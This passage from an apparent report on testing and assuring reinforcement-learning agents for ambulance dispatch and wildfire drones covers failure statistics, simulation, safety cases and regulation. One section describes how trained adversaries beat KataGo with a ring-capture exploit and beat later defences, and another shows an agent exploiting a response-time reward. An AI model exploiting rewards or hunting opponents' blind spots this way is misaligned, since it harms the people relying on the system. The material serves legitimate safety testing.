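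Other people also adapt to the agent. If the software regularly leaves a district without an ambulance, a neighbouring service may start to station one near the border, or local volunteers may respond more often. Crews that expect a long drive to another station may take longer to report that they are free. Old records show how people behaved under the previous rules, so a simulation that replays them cannot show these reactions. The new policy could therefore perform better or worse than it did in testing.

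### Response time and survival

Ambulance services want to save lives and prevent lasting harm, but they usually measure response time because they can record it for every call. Response time matters most for conditions such as cardiac arrest, where a few minutes can decide whether a patient lives. The same delay makes little difference to a patient with a broken wrist. An agent rewarded for reducing average response time treats a minute saved for either patient as equally valuable.

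A response-time target can create a different problem. Suppose the agent loses one point for any arrival after 8 minutes, however late, so that arriving after 9 minutes scores the same as arriving after 40. If an ambulance can no longer reach a patient within 8 minutes, the agent may hold it back for a new call that it can still reach in time. This is not goal misgeneralisation, because the agent is pursuing the reward it was given.

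The average response time can also improve while responses in one area get slower. Suppose a service receives 900 calls a month from a town and 100 from a remote valley, and it moves the valley's only ambulance to the town. The town's average response time falls from 8 minutes to 6.5, while the valley's rises from 10 minutes to 20. The average across all calls still falls, from 8.2 minutes to 7.85.

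The valley's population is older, so 30 of every 100 cardiac arrests happen there, although only a tenth of calls come from it. Suppose the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest is 30% if help arrives in 6.5 minutes, 26% in 8 minutes, 21% in 10 and 7% in 20. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every response takes its district's average time.

| | Ambulance in the valley | Ambulance moved to the town |
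|---|---|---|
| Average response in the town | 8 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Average response in the valley | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Average response overall | 8.2 minutes | 7.85 minutes |
| Survivors per 100 cardiac arrests in the town | 26 | 30 |
| Survivors per 100 cardiac arrests in the valley | 21 | 7 |
| Survivors per 100 cardiac arrests overall | 24.5 | 23.1 |

An agent trained to minimize average response time would make the move, because it cuts the average by 21 seconds. But fewer people survive, and a valley resident's chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by two-thirds.

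Changing the reward to expected survival would keep the ambulance in the valley in this case, but not always. If the valley had only 10 of every 100 cardiac arrests, moving the ambulance would raise total survivors from 25.5 to 27.7 but cut the valley's survival rate to a third of its former level. The public and its representatives, not the training process, should decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. If they decide that the average wait should not exceed 12 minutes, engineers can add that limit to training in the same way as a safety budget. The limit has to apply to each district separately, because the county-wide average of 7.85 minutes is well below it.

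## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

An ambulance service that responds to two major accidents a year has about an 85% chance of seeing none during a month-long trial of new dispatch software. A month without a serious failure is therefore weak evidence about how the software would handle a major accident. Any claim that failures are rare faces the same problem, and a short calculation gives the number of trials needed to support it.

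### What a clean record proves

Suppose a drone fails on each mission with probability p. If missions are independent, it completes n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean record unlikely, so engineers can rule out every value of p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

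p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all without failure | Highest failure probability not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Even if all 20 episodes that RobustRLlib ran per condition had succeeded, the failure probability could still be as high as 14%. (The 17% given earlier for 20 attempts without a failure came from a two-sided interval, which also allows for error in the other direction.) When there are no failures, the upper limit on failures per hour is about 3 divided by the hours flown. Even if Loon had had no failures in its nearly 3,000 hours over the Pacific, its failure rate could have been as high as about one per 1,000 hours.

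*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without a crash.

To show that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need 2,995 trials if none fails, about 4,740 if one fails, and about 6,300 if two do. Before testing starts, they have to choose how many failures they will accept. Suppose they plan to fly a drone on 2,995 missions without a failure, see one failure, and decide to fly about 1,750 more. A drone with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because the extra missions give it a second chance to pass.

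A drone also has to be much better than the requirement to be likely to pass. One that fails once in 10,000 missions, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

### When the bound does not hold

The calculation assumes that trials are independent. Suppose engineers fly 300 missions a day for ten days, and the drone fails only in a certain wind that lasts all day. All missions on the same day then succeed or fail together, so 3,000 clean missions count as only ten independent trials, and the failure probability could still be as high as 26%. Usually the dependence is weaker. If m missions share a day and their outcomes have a correlation of r, n missions are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the 3,000 missions to the equivalent of about 750, which raises the upper limit on the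 failure probability from 0.1% to 0.4%.

Test missions must also resemble real ones. If one mission in ten is in heavy smoke, 3,000 missions without a failure include only 300 in heavy smoke, so the upper limit on the failure rate in heavy smoke is 1%, compared with 0.1% overall. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% in both light and heavy smoke takes 2,995 missions without a failure in each. If the missions are simulated, the limit applies only to the simulator, because the calculation doesn't account for differences between simulated and real missions.

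Finally, the policy must stay the same throughout testing. Engineers who find a crash on mission 2,000 will probably, and sensibly, retrain the policy to prevent similar crashes, but the count of crash-free missions then starts again at zero.

### Testing a method and testing a policy

Two training runs of the same method can produce policies that fail at very different rates. Each run starts from a random seed, which affects the network's initial weights and the experience it learns from, and small early differences can grow. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot with identical settings. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked like the results of different algorithms.

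In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues found that many papers reported average scores from a handful of runs without showing how uncertain those averages were. Some of the apparent improvements between algorithms were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers recommended reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores so that one very good or bad run has less influence.

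The studies described earlier ranged from a single training run to 30 seeds per agent. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) reviews 49 studies of such testing. It lists among the field's main problems inconsistent fault detection caused by randomness, reliance on simple tasks, and a lack of validation in real applications.

Failure rates also vary between agents. Uesato and colleagues tested five agents on each of two simulated tasks. On a driving task, the best agent hit a wall about once in 2,700 episodes and the worst about once in 200. On a task in which a humanoid robot had to stay standing, the best agent fell once in 180,000 episodes and the worst once in 60,000.

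Researchers who compare methods need many seeds to learn what a typical training run produces, but a fire service will fly one particular policy and needs to know how often that policy fails. Suppose 90% of a method's training runs produce a policy that fails once in 10,000 missions, and the other 10% produce one that fails once in 100. The average failure probability is about 1 in 900, which is wrong for both kinds of policy. Even if researchers tested ten seeds and all ten policies were good, up to 26% of future training runs could produce a bad one, by the same formula as before.

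Choosing the best of several policies by their test results can also make failures look rarer than they are. Suppose engineers train 20 policies, each of which fails on 3% of missions, and test each one on 100 missions. Each policy has about a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 62%. That policy is no better than the others, so the engineers need to test it again on new missions and apply the bound to those results instead of the first 100.

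### Finding rare failures in simulation

Random testing spends most of its time on missions in which nothing difficult happens. *Importance sampling* tests difficult conditions more often and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of condition x in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure probability is

(1/n) × Σ w(x)c, where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

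Here c is 1 if the mission fails and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over the n test missions.

Suppose a drone encounters a violent downdraught in one mission in 1,000, and crashes in 20% of those missions and in no others. Its failure probability is 0.02%, so random testing would produce an average of one crash per 5,000 missions. Engineers instead simulate 1,000 missions, put a downdraught in half of them, and see about 100 crashes. They weight each crash by 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the added downdraughts, which gives the correct estimate of 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.02%. Random testing would need about 555,000 missions to be equally precise.

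In this example, the engineers already knew which condition was dangerous, whereas Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict which conditions were. Agents fail far more often early in training, so the researchers recorded the starting conditions and outcome of each training episode. From the conditions and the stage of training, the network learned to predict the probability of failure, f(x). This approach relies on the finished agent failing in situations similar to those where its earlier versions failed.

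To find a failure quickly, the method draws many starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. To estimate how often the agent fails, it draws conditions at random and accepts each one with probability √f(x), the square root of its predicted risk. A condition with a 4% predicted risk is therefore twice as likely to be accepted as one with a 1% risk. The method uses the square root because it gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct. The simulator runs only the accepted conditions, and weighting corrects the result as before. The table gives the number of episodes needed, and its figures for finding a failure are for the median agent.

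| Task | Goal | Random testing | With failure predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving | Estimate the failure probability | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | Estimate the failure probability | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

An estimate counted as good enough if it was within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. The savings are smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover every weakness, while a search for one failure needs to find only one. Finding a humanoid failure took 6 minutes of computing time instead of 77 hours. With the time to train the predictor included, the search took 61 times less computing time.

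The humanoid had trained for about 300,000 episodes, and random testing would have needed more than that for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall. Engineers who tested for as long as they trained could easily have concluded that the robot never fell. Random testing was also poor at choosing between policies. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training, 36 had no failures by the end of random testing, so the researchers could not rank those 36. With the failure predictor, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

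A simpler method retests the agent on the conditions that made it fail during training. On the humanoid task, this method took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median agent. It found none in one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those starting positions but still fell from others.

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate when the predictor misses a danger. Suppose the drone also crashes in 10% of missions with low sun in the camera, and 1% of missions have low sun. Its true failure probability is then 0.12%. But the predictor rates low sun as safe, so only one test mission in 10,000 includes it. In 99% of tests with 1,000 missions, no low-sun crash occurs, and the estimate stays near 0.02%, a sixth of the true value. In the remaining 1%, a single crash has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%, which makes the estimate correct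 on average across many tests.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and relying on the random tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. The random tests would not help much here, since 1,000 random missions would produce only about one crash.

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. It treats testing as a reinforcement learning problem in which the tester chooses disturbances, such as gusts, at each step. The tester's reward is the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, with a penalty at the end if there was no failure. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the tester learns to favor likely failures. For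 example, if one crash requires five gusts that each have a probability of 1 in 10, and another requires one gust with a probability of 1 in 100, the tester favors the second because it is 1,000 times as likely. Engineers get a realistic failure to fix, but they still need another method to estimate how often the system fails.

### Correcting simulations with a few real trials

All these savings are in simulated trials. To learn about the real system, engineers can repeat some simulated trials in reality and use the differences to correct the rest. The statistical method is called *prediction-powered inference*. If Y is the score in a real trial and f is the score in the matching simulation, the estimate of the real average is

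average of (Y − f) over the paired trials + average of f over the other simulations

Suppose the drone succeeds in 80% of 50 real missions, 90% of the matching simulations, and 92% of 5,000 other simulated missions. The simulator overestimates success by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 82%. This is higher than the 80% observed because the 50 real missions were slightly harder than average, judging by the extra simulations.

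*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) combines real and simulated trials to evaluate a robot arm that had learned from demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. The researchers tested how well it handled other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They ran five real trials with each of 60 objects, and simulated these objects and up to 700 others. The 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide with the real trials alone and 0.160 wide with the simulations added. This saved over 25% of the real trials that would otherwise have been needed for an interval that narrow.

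The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts which real trials go well. In that experiment, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved just over 20%. In a third experiment, the correlation was about zero and thousands of simulations did not help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate for fine robot manipulation and reconstructs its simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting.

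The method's guarantee requires the real and simulated trials to come from the same range of conditions. Badithela and colleagues took their extra simulated objects from a separate library and removed types that had no real counterpart, so their experiment met this requirement only approximately. Their policies learned from demonstrations, but the method should work the same way for policies trained by reinforcement learning, because the calculation uses only scores.

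The method helps much less when failures are rare. If simulation and reality agree in all 60 pairs, they could still disagree on up to 4.9% of missions, and running more simulations does not reduce that figure. Showing that real failures occur less than once in 1,000 missions would take thousands of real missions, unless engineers have other reasons to trust the simulator.

### Evaluating a policy from old records

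Ambulance services have records of millions of past decisions, and it would be safer to test a new policy on those than on patients. *Off-policy evaluation* does this by giving more weight to past decisions that the new policy would probably have made too. For each decision, the importance ratio ρ is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old one would. The estimated return of the new policy is the average over all recorded episodes of

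ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T × G

where G is the return of the episode and T is its number of decisions.

This works well for a single decision. Suppose dispatchers chose at random, sending the nearest ambulance to 80% of calls and the second-nearest to 20%, and the new policy always sends the second-nearest. The 20% of calls that match the new policy have a ratio of 1 / 0.2 = 5, and the rest have a ratio of 0. Of 10,000 calls, about 2,000 contribute, which is enough to estimate an average response time.

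The ratios multiply across steps, so long flights are difficult to evaluate this way. Suppose the old policy chose left or right with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses left 66% of the time. The ratio at each step averages 1, but its square averages about 1.1. Over 100 steps, the square of the product averages 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Dividing the number of recorded flights by this figure gives a rough equivalent in real trials, so 13,800 recorded flights would provide about as much evidence as one flight with the new policy. At ten decisions a second, 100 steps take ten seconds. A one-minute flight has 600 steps, which raises the divisor to about 7 × 10²⁴.

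Ambulance decisions are less frequent, but each one changes which vehicles are available for later calls. A service with 100,000 calls a year makes about 274 dispatch decisions a day. If the squared ratio averages 1.1 for each decision, the square of the product of one day's ratios averages about 200 billion.

Researchers can reduce this variation by capping the ratios or by using a learned model to predict what would have happened. Both methods replace some random error with systematic error. For example, a model trained on records that include no flooded roads will predict ordinary travel times for a flooded road, and adding more such records won't correct the error.

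Records also contain no outcomes for actions that nobody took. If dispatchers always sent the nearest ambulance, the old policy's probability for any other choice is zero, and the ratio is undefined. Human dispatchers do not record the probability of each choice, so analysts must estimate it from the information in the record. If a dispatcher sent a second ambulance because the caller sounded frightened, but the record contains only the address and the complaint, analysts may wrongly conclude that sending two ambulances makes outcomes worse.

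### Superhuman players with a systematic weakness

A policy can have an excellent record over a very large number of trials and still fail almost every time in one situation. A clear example is KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go that learned mainly by playing against itself and normally beats the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves, but during training and play it could run KataGo's network on any position to see how KataGo would respond.

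The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. After the researchers added a rule against this, that adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second one, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one step of looking ahead. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than any human. With 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

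The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. It won by exploiting one weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, lists the expert's 14 wins in 15 games against a leading KataGo-based program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

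For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo in an official game for the first time in July 2026, with a two-stone head start (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). Shin went on to win the three-game series 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*).

KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Ordinary games almost never produced the right kind of ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning would have given no warning either, because it typically stayed above 99% until shortly before KataGo lost the ring, often until the move before.

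### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against one later network at just 32 visits. But after further training against that network, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's continued training on such positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new program built with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches. The team then trained new attackers against each defended program.

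| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Offers KataGo a bad exchange of stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
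| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when its opponent had 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. Each defended program learned to resist the attacks it had seen but remained vulnerable to variations that a human would find no harder to handle. Retesting a repaired policy only on the failure that prompted the repair would have missed this vulnerability. The attack in the table's first row took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

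More recent designs mix convolutional and transformer layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues) reports that such a network cut the ring attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 recorded games. Those games came from the original adversary, so the result does not measure how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo has also released transformer networks, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei has found them significantly stronger than the older ones. Earlier gains in strength did not remove the weakness, so the new networks need their own tests against new attackers.

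KataGo's 97% loss rate against a trained adversary is not an estimate of how often a drone would crash in a wildfire, because a fire does not search for the drone's weaknesses. The effect of a weakness on the failure rate depends on how often the agent meets situations that expose it. If one opponent in 10,000 knows the ring attack, KataGo loses about one game in 10,000 to it. If the attack spreads to one opponent in ten, KataGo loses almost 10% of its games to it, although its weights have not changed. A drone's failure probability can rise in the same way if fires that expose its weakness become more common, and thousands of missions without a failure in earlier years would not reveal that risk.

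### Conditions missing from the test

More trials reduce uncertainty only about the conditions that the trials include. Suppose a share g of real missions takes place in conditions that the test left out. If n test missions were all clean, the highest overall failure probability that engineers cannot rule out is about

(1 − g) × 3/n + g

because the drone might fail every time in the missing conditions. With 3,000 clean missions and g at 2%, the limit is 2.1%. With a million clean missions, it is still 2.0%. A simulator without crosswinds, or one in which the fastest edge of every fire is downwind, leaves the same gap however long it runs.

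The share g is hard to measure. If engineers review 300 real missions chosen at random and find none with conditions that the test left out, g could still be as high as 1%. That limit also assumes that they would recognise a new condition and that next year's missions will be like this year's. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to give reasons for believing that g is small. Engineers can reduce g by adding conditions to the test or by forbidding flights in untested conditions. Forbidding flights works only if the crew can tell before launch, or early enough in flight, that the wind or smoke is outside the tested range.

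## What a deployment decision should rest on: safety arguments, staged trials and law

A fire service that grounds its drones in untested winds assumes, among other things, that the crew can measure the wind and that the drones fail no more often in real winds than in simulated ones of the same strength. A safety case states each assumption as a claim and gives the evidence for it, so that an outsider can look for the weakest one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition that ties the case to "a given application in a given operating environment". A case for watching grass fires by day therefore does not cover timber fires at night.

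Suppose the main claim is that the drone fails on fewer than 0.5% of missions. Tests put its failure probability at no more than 0.1% in the tested conditions, and a review of past missions suggests that no more than 2% fall outside those conditions. If the detector and fallback controller prevent a failure on 90% of those unfamiliar missions, the overall failure probability is at most

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10% ≈ 0.3%

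The claim holds, but two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from untested conditions. The claim also depends on the detector and fallback working 90% of the time, which is the hardest figure to support. If they worked only half the time, the total risk would be 1.1% and the claim would fail.

### Building a safety case in six stages

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building safety cases for machine learning components. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it into AMLAS-RL, which has the same six stages.

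| Stage | What the team does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the system, its surroundings and the policy's role | Safety requirements for the policy |
| 2. Requirements | Puts those requirements into terms that engineers can train and test for | Reinforcement learning safety requirements |
| 3. Data management | Decides what the simulator must reproduce, and plans training and tests | Data requirements with a justification, a training plan and two test plans |
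| 4. Learning | Designs the reward, trains candidate policies and picks one | Development log, policy and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Has a separate team look for failures | Verification results and log |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the whole system in realistic scenarios | Integration results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

At each stage, the team also writes an argument that links the evidence from that stage to the claims. If a policy fails a stage, the team returns to an earlier one.

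Reinforcement learning changes stages 2 and 3 the most. A requirement for an image detector can apply to a single output, such as a box drawn around a pedestrian, but a single turn of a drone is rarely safe or unsafe in itself, so the requirements have to cover whole sequences of actions. The simulator also generates the data as the agent acts, which leaves no fixed dataset to inspect, so Imrie and colleagues apply AMLAS's four tests of data to the simulator. For the drone, engineers would ask whether the simulated camera matches the real one (relevance), whether simulated gusts move the aircraft correctly (accuracy), whether training includes enough heavy smoke (balance), and whether it covers all the operating conditions (completeness).

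The developers write one of the two test plans. The verification team writes the other and keeps it from the developers so that they cannot tune the policy to pass it.

### A delivery vehicle that passed until someone moved the starting point

Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a target before its energy runs out after 250 time steps. An obstacle and eight zones that could damage its cargo lie on the way. The vehicle must succeed on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in the zones and hit the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions.

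The developers trained a policy with an actor-critic method and tested it from random starting positions. The verification team repeated this test and added 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour, then used a program to calculate the probability of each outcome from that model.

| | Requirement | Developers' test | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle | Simplified model |
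|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in zones | No more than 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy met every requirement from random starts but missed two when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should go back to stage 3 and revise its plans.

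Even the passing results give only weak support. A 60.2% success rate in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate as low as about 58%. The limit on time in the zones applies to each mission, but the test results are averages across missions. If 80% of missions spent 5 steps in the zones and 20% spent 60, the average would be 16, but one mission in five would break the limit.

The paper also contains two formula errors. As printed, the reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so hitting the obstacle would earn the vehicle 10 points. The formulas for the simplified model swap the codes for a collision and an arrival, so they would require a collision on at least 60% of missions. Both are probably writing mistakes, because the trained vehicle usually avoided the obstacle and the results are plausible. In a real safety case, an independent team should check the formulas as well as the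 test scores to catch such errors.

The example stops at stage 5 and assumes that the simulator reproduces the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. Imrie and colleagues plan to use a physical robot to study what evidence a team needs when it trains a policy in simulation and then uses it on a real machine. They also want to examine how the reward designed in stage 4 affects the data requirements from stage 3, since the reward influences which situations the agent visits.

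The cleanup boat's simulator left out a limit on motor response. A safety case could address gaps like this with separate claims about motor response, sensor delay and the effect of wind, each backed by measurements on the real machine. It could also include matched trials in simulation and reality, and use simulated results as evidence only in conditions where the two agree.

### Giving the policy control in stages

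Problems that tests missed will still appear in real use, so operators can increase the policy's influence gradually. The five stages and stopping rules below are proposals, not requirements from a standard.

**Replay** runs the policy on records of past events that it did not train on, using only the information available at the time. It requires few resources and can include the worst days of the past decade. It reveals software faults, missing inputs and obviously bad choices, but not how events would have unfolded if someone had followed the policy. Engineers should return the policy to training if experienced dispatchers or pilots judge any of its choices dangerous and the cause is not a simple data error.

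In **silent running**, the policy receives live data and logs its decisions, but nobody sees them until later. This reveals late sensor readings, slow computation and changes since the records were made. If an ambulance service makes 274 dispatches a day and the policy's choice differs from the dispatcher's in 10% of them, there would be about 820 differences to review in a month. Reviewers should not know which choice came from the software. The policy should go back for more work if reviewers prefer the dispatchers' choices overall, or if it makes even one choice that would probably have led to a death.

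Running a policy silently, while humans make the decisions, cannot show how its mistakes would build up, because its choices don't affect the situations it faces next. When a new call comes in, the ambulances are where human dispatchers left them, and a silent drone policy receives only the observations that the pilot's flying produces.

The **advice** stage also tests how recommendations affect people's decisions. In the teaching case *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a frozen policy recommends instructions for aircraft, and the human controller decides whether to pass them to the pilot. Staff may follow bad advice or ignore good advice, and in the Copenhagen trial, accurate alerts did not clearly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest. A service can measure the effect by choosing at random which shifts receive advice. It can also include wrong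 recommendations in training exercises and count how many of them staff catch. Advice should stop if it makes decisions worse, or if staff accept most of the wrong recommendations in the exercises.

The teaching case also suggests showing the controller the critic's prediction of future reward as a sign of confidence. That would be a poor safeguard on its own, because KataGo's predicted chance of winning gave no warning of the ring attack.

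Under **supervised control**, the policy acts and a person can take over. This is the first stage that tests the policy on the real-world consequences of its own actions. However, engineers can't observe what would have happened without a takeover. If a drone flies 1,000 missions with no crashes and 12 takeovers, its failure rate without a supervisor could be anywhere from 0% to 1.2%, even before allowing for chance. Engineers can narrow this range by simulating each flight from the moment of takeover. They should pause the trial after any serious harm, or any takeover that would have come too late to prevent harm, until they know the cause.

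**Wider control** adds more districts, harsher weather or more drones per supervisor, preferably one at a time. It can reveal faults that affect many vehicles at once and changes in how other people behave. It still cannot rule out very rare failures, so the operator needs a stopping rule for less serious ones. Suppose the safety case claims that the drone loses the fire front on one mission in 1,000. In 500 missions, a drone with that failure rate has a 1.4% chance of losing the front three or more times, while one that fails ten times as often has an 88% chance. Three such failures would be a good reason to return to supervised control.

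### When the policy changes

After an agent is retrained, its earlier test results are no longer valid, though the hazard descriptions, test scenarios and measurements of the simulator may be. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls a system that stays fixed in use "learned" and requires safety assurance for every new version.

This limits how often engineers can update a policy that depends on evidence from real missions. A fleet that flies 100 missions a month would need 30 months to fly the 2,995 failure-free missions needed to support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. If engineers retrained the policy every month, each version would fly only 100 missions, which even with no failures could rule out only failure probabilities above 3%.

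Old flights can provide some evidence about a new version if it would have given the same commands throughout. But a ten-minute flight contains 6,000 decisions. Even if the update changes only one decision in 10,000, about 45% of flights would contain at least one change, and nobody knows how those flights would have ended with the new version.

A policy that keeps learning in use changes before these tests can be completed. The FAA calls such systems "learning" and treats their assurance as a research problem, because the safety case would have to cover the learning process instead of one set of weights. A policy with frozen weights and a changing memory state is easier to assure because the same program runs on every mission, but its tests still need to last as long as real missions.

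Safety evidence may also need to be reassessed when the hardware changes, because rounding the network's numbers to run on new hardware can alter its choices. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that under European aviation guidance, a new onboard computer requires an analysis of which safety objectives need reassessment.

### European law on emergency dispatch

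The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it evaluates emergency calls, triages emergency patients, or is used to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or to prioritise their dispatch (Annex III, point 5). A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027.

Several of the duties match the evidence discussed so far. Article 9 requires developers to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, including resilience to errors and faults, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it in a safe state, which for ambulance dispatch has to be one where ambulances still go out.

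The Act sets no acceptable failure rate. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the developer planned and assessed from the start. A developer could therefore plan some retraining at the outset, but would still need evidence that the planned changes are safe.

### Aviation rules in Europe and the United States

Aviation authorities assign software a design assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would at first accept only systems trained by supervised learning before use, and none at levels A or B.

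In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of its AI concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications that would apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation. These cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EU aviation law generally exempts firefighting flights by public authorities unless a country chooses to apply it, so national rules may govern a European wildfire drone.

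Technical standards are further behind. The *WG-114* page of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards group, lists the first joint European and American standard for machine learning as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the first version will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning. By 30 June 2027, EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what reinforcement learning would need.

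The FAA decides case by case. For example, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show the safety of a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is at level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety, and the pilot makes the decision. The FAA considers small drones ideal for gaining early experience, and suggests that level D may be suitable even for drone systems whose failure could cause a loss of control. A wildfire drone might therefore be approved this way, but its maker would have to agree with the FAA on the evidence. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ended in 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for flight control and collision avoidance.

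### US federal rules on high-impact AI

US federal agencies also have to follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office, OMB, issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety, with or without human oversight. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for safety-critical functions of emergency services or to move robots, vehicles or craft on land, at sea or in the air. AI that steers a Forest Service drone or a federal sampling boat would therefore probably qualify. The memorandum does not cover a county ambulance service, because it applies only to federal agencies.

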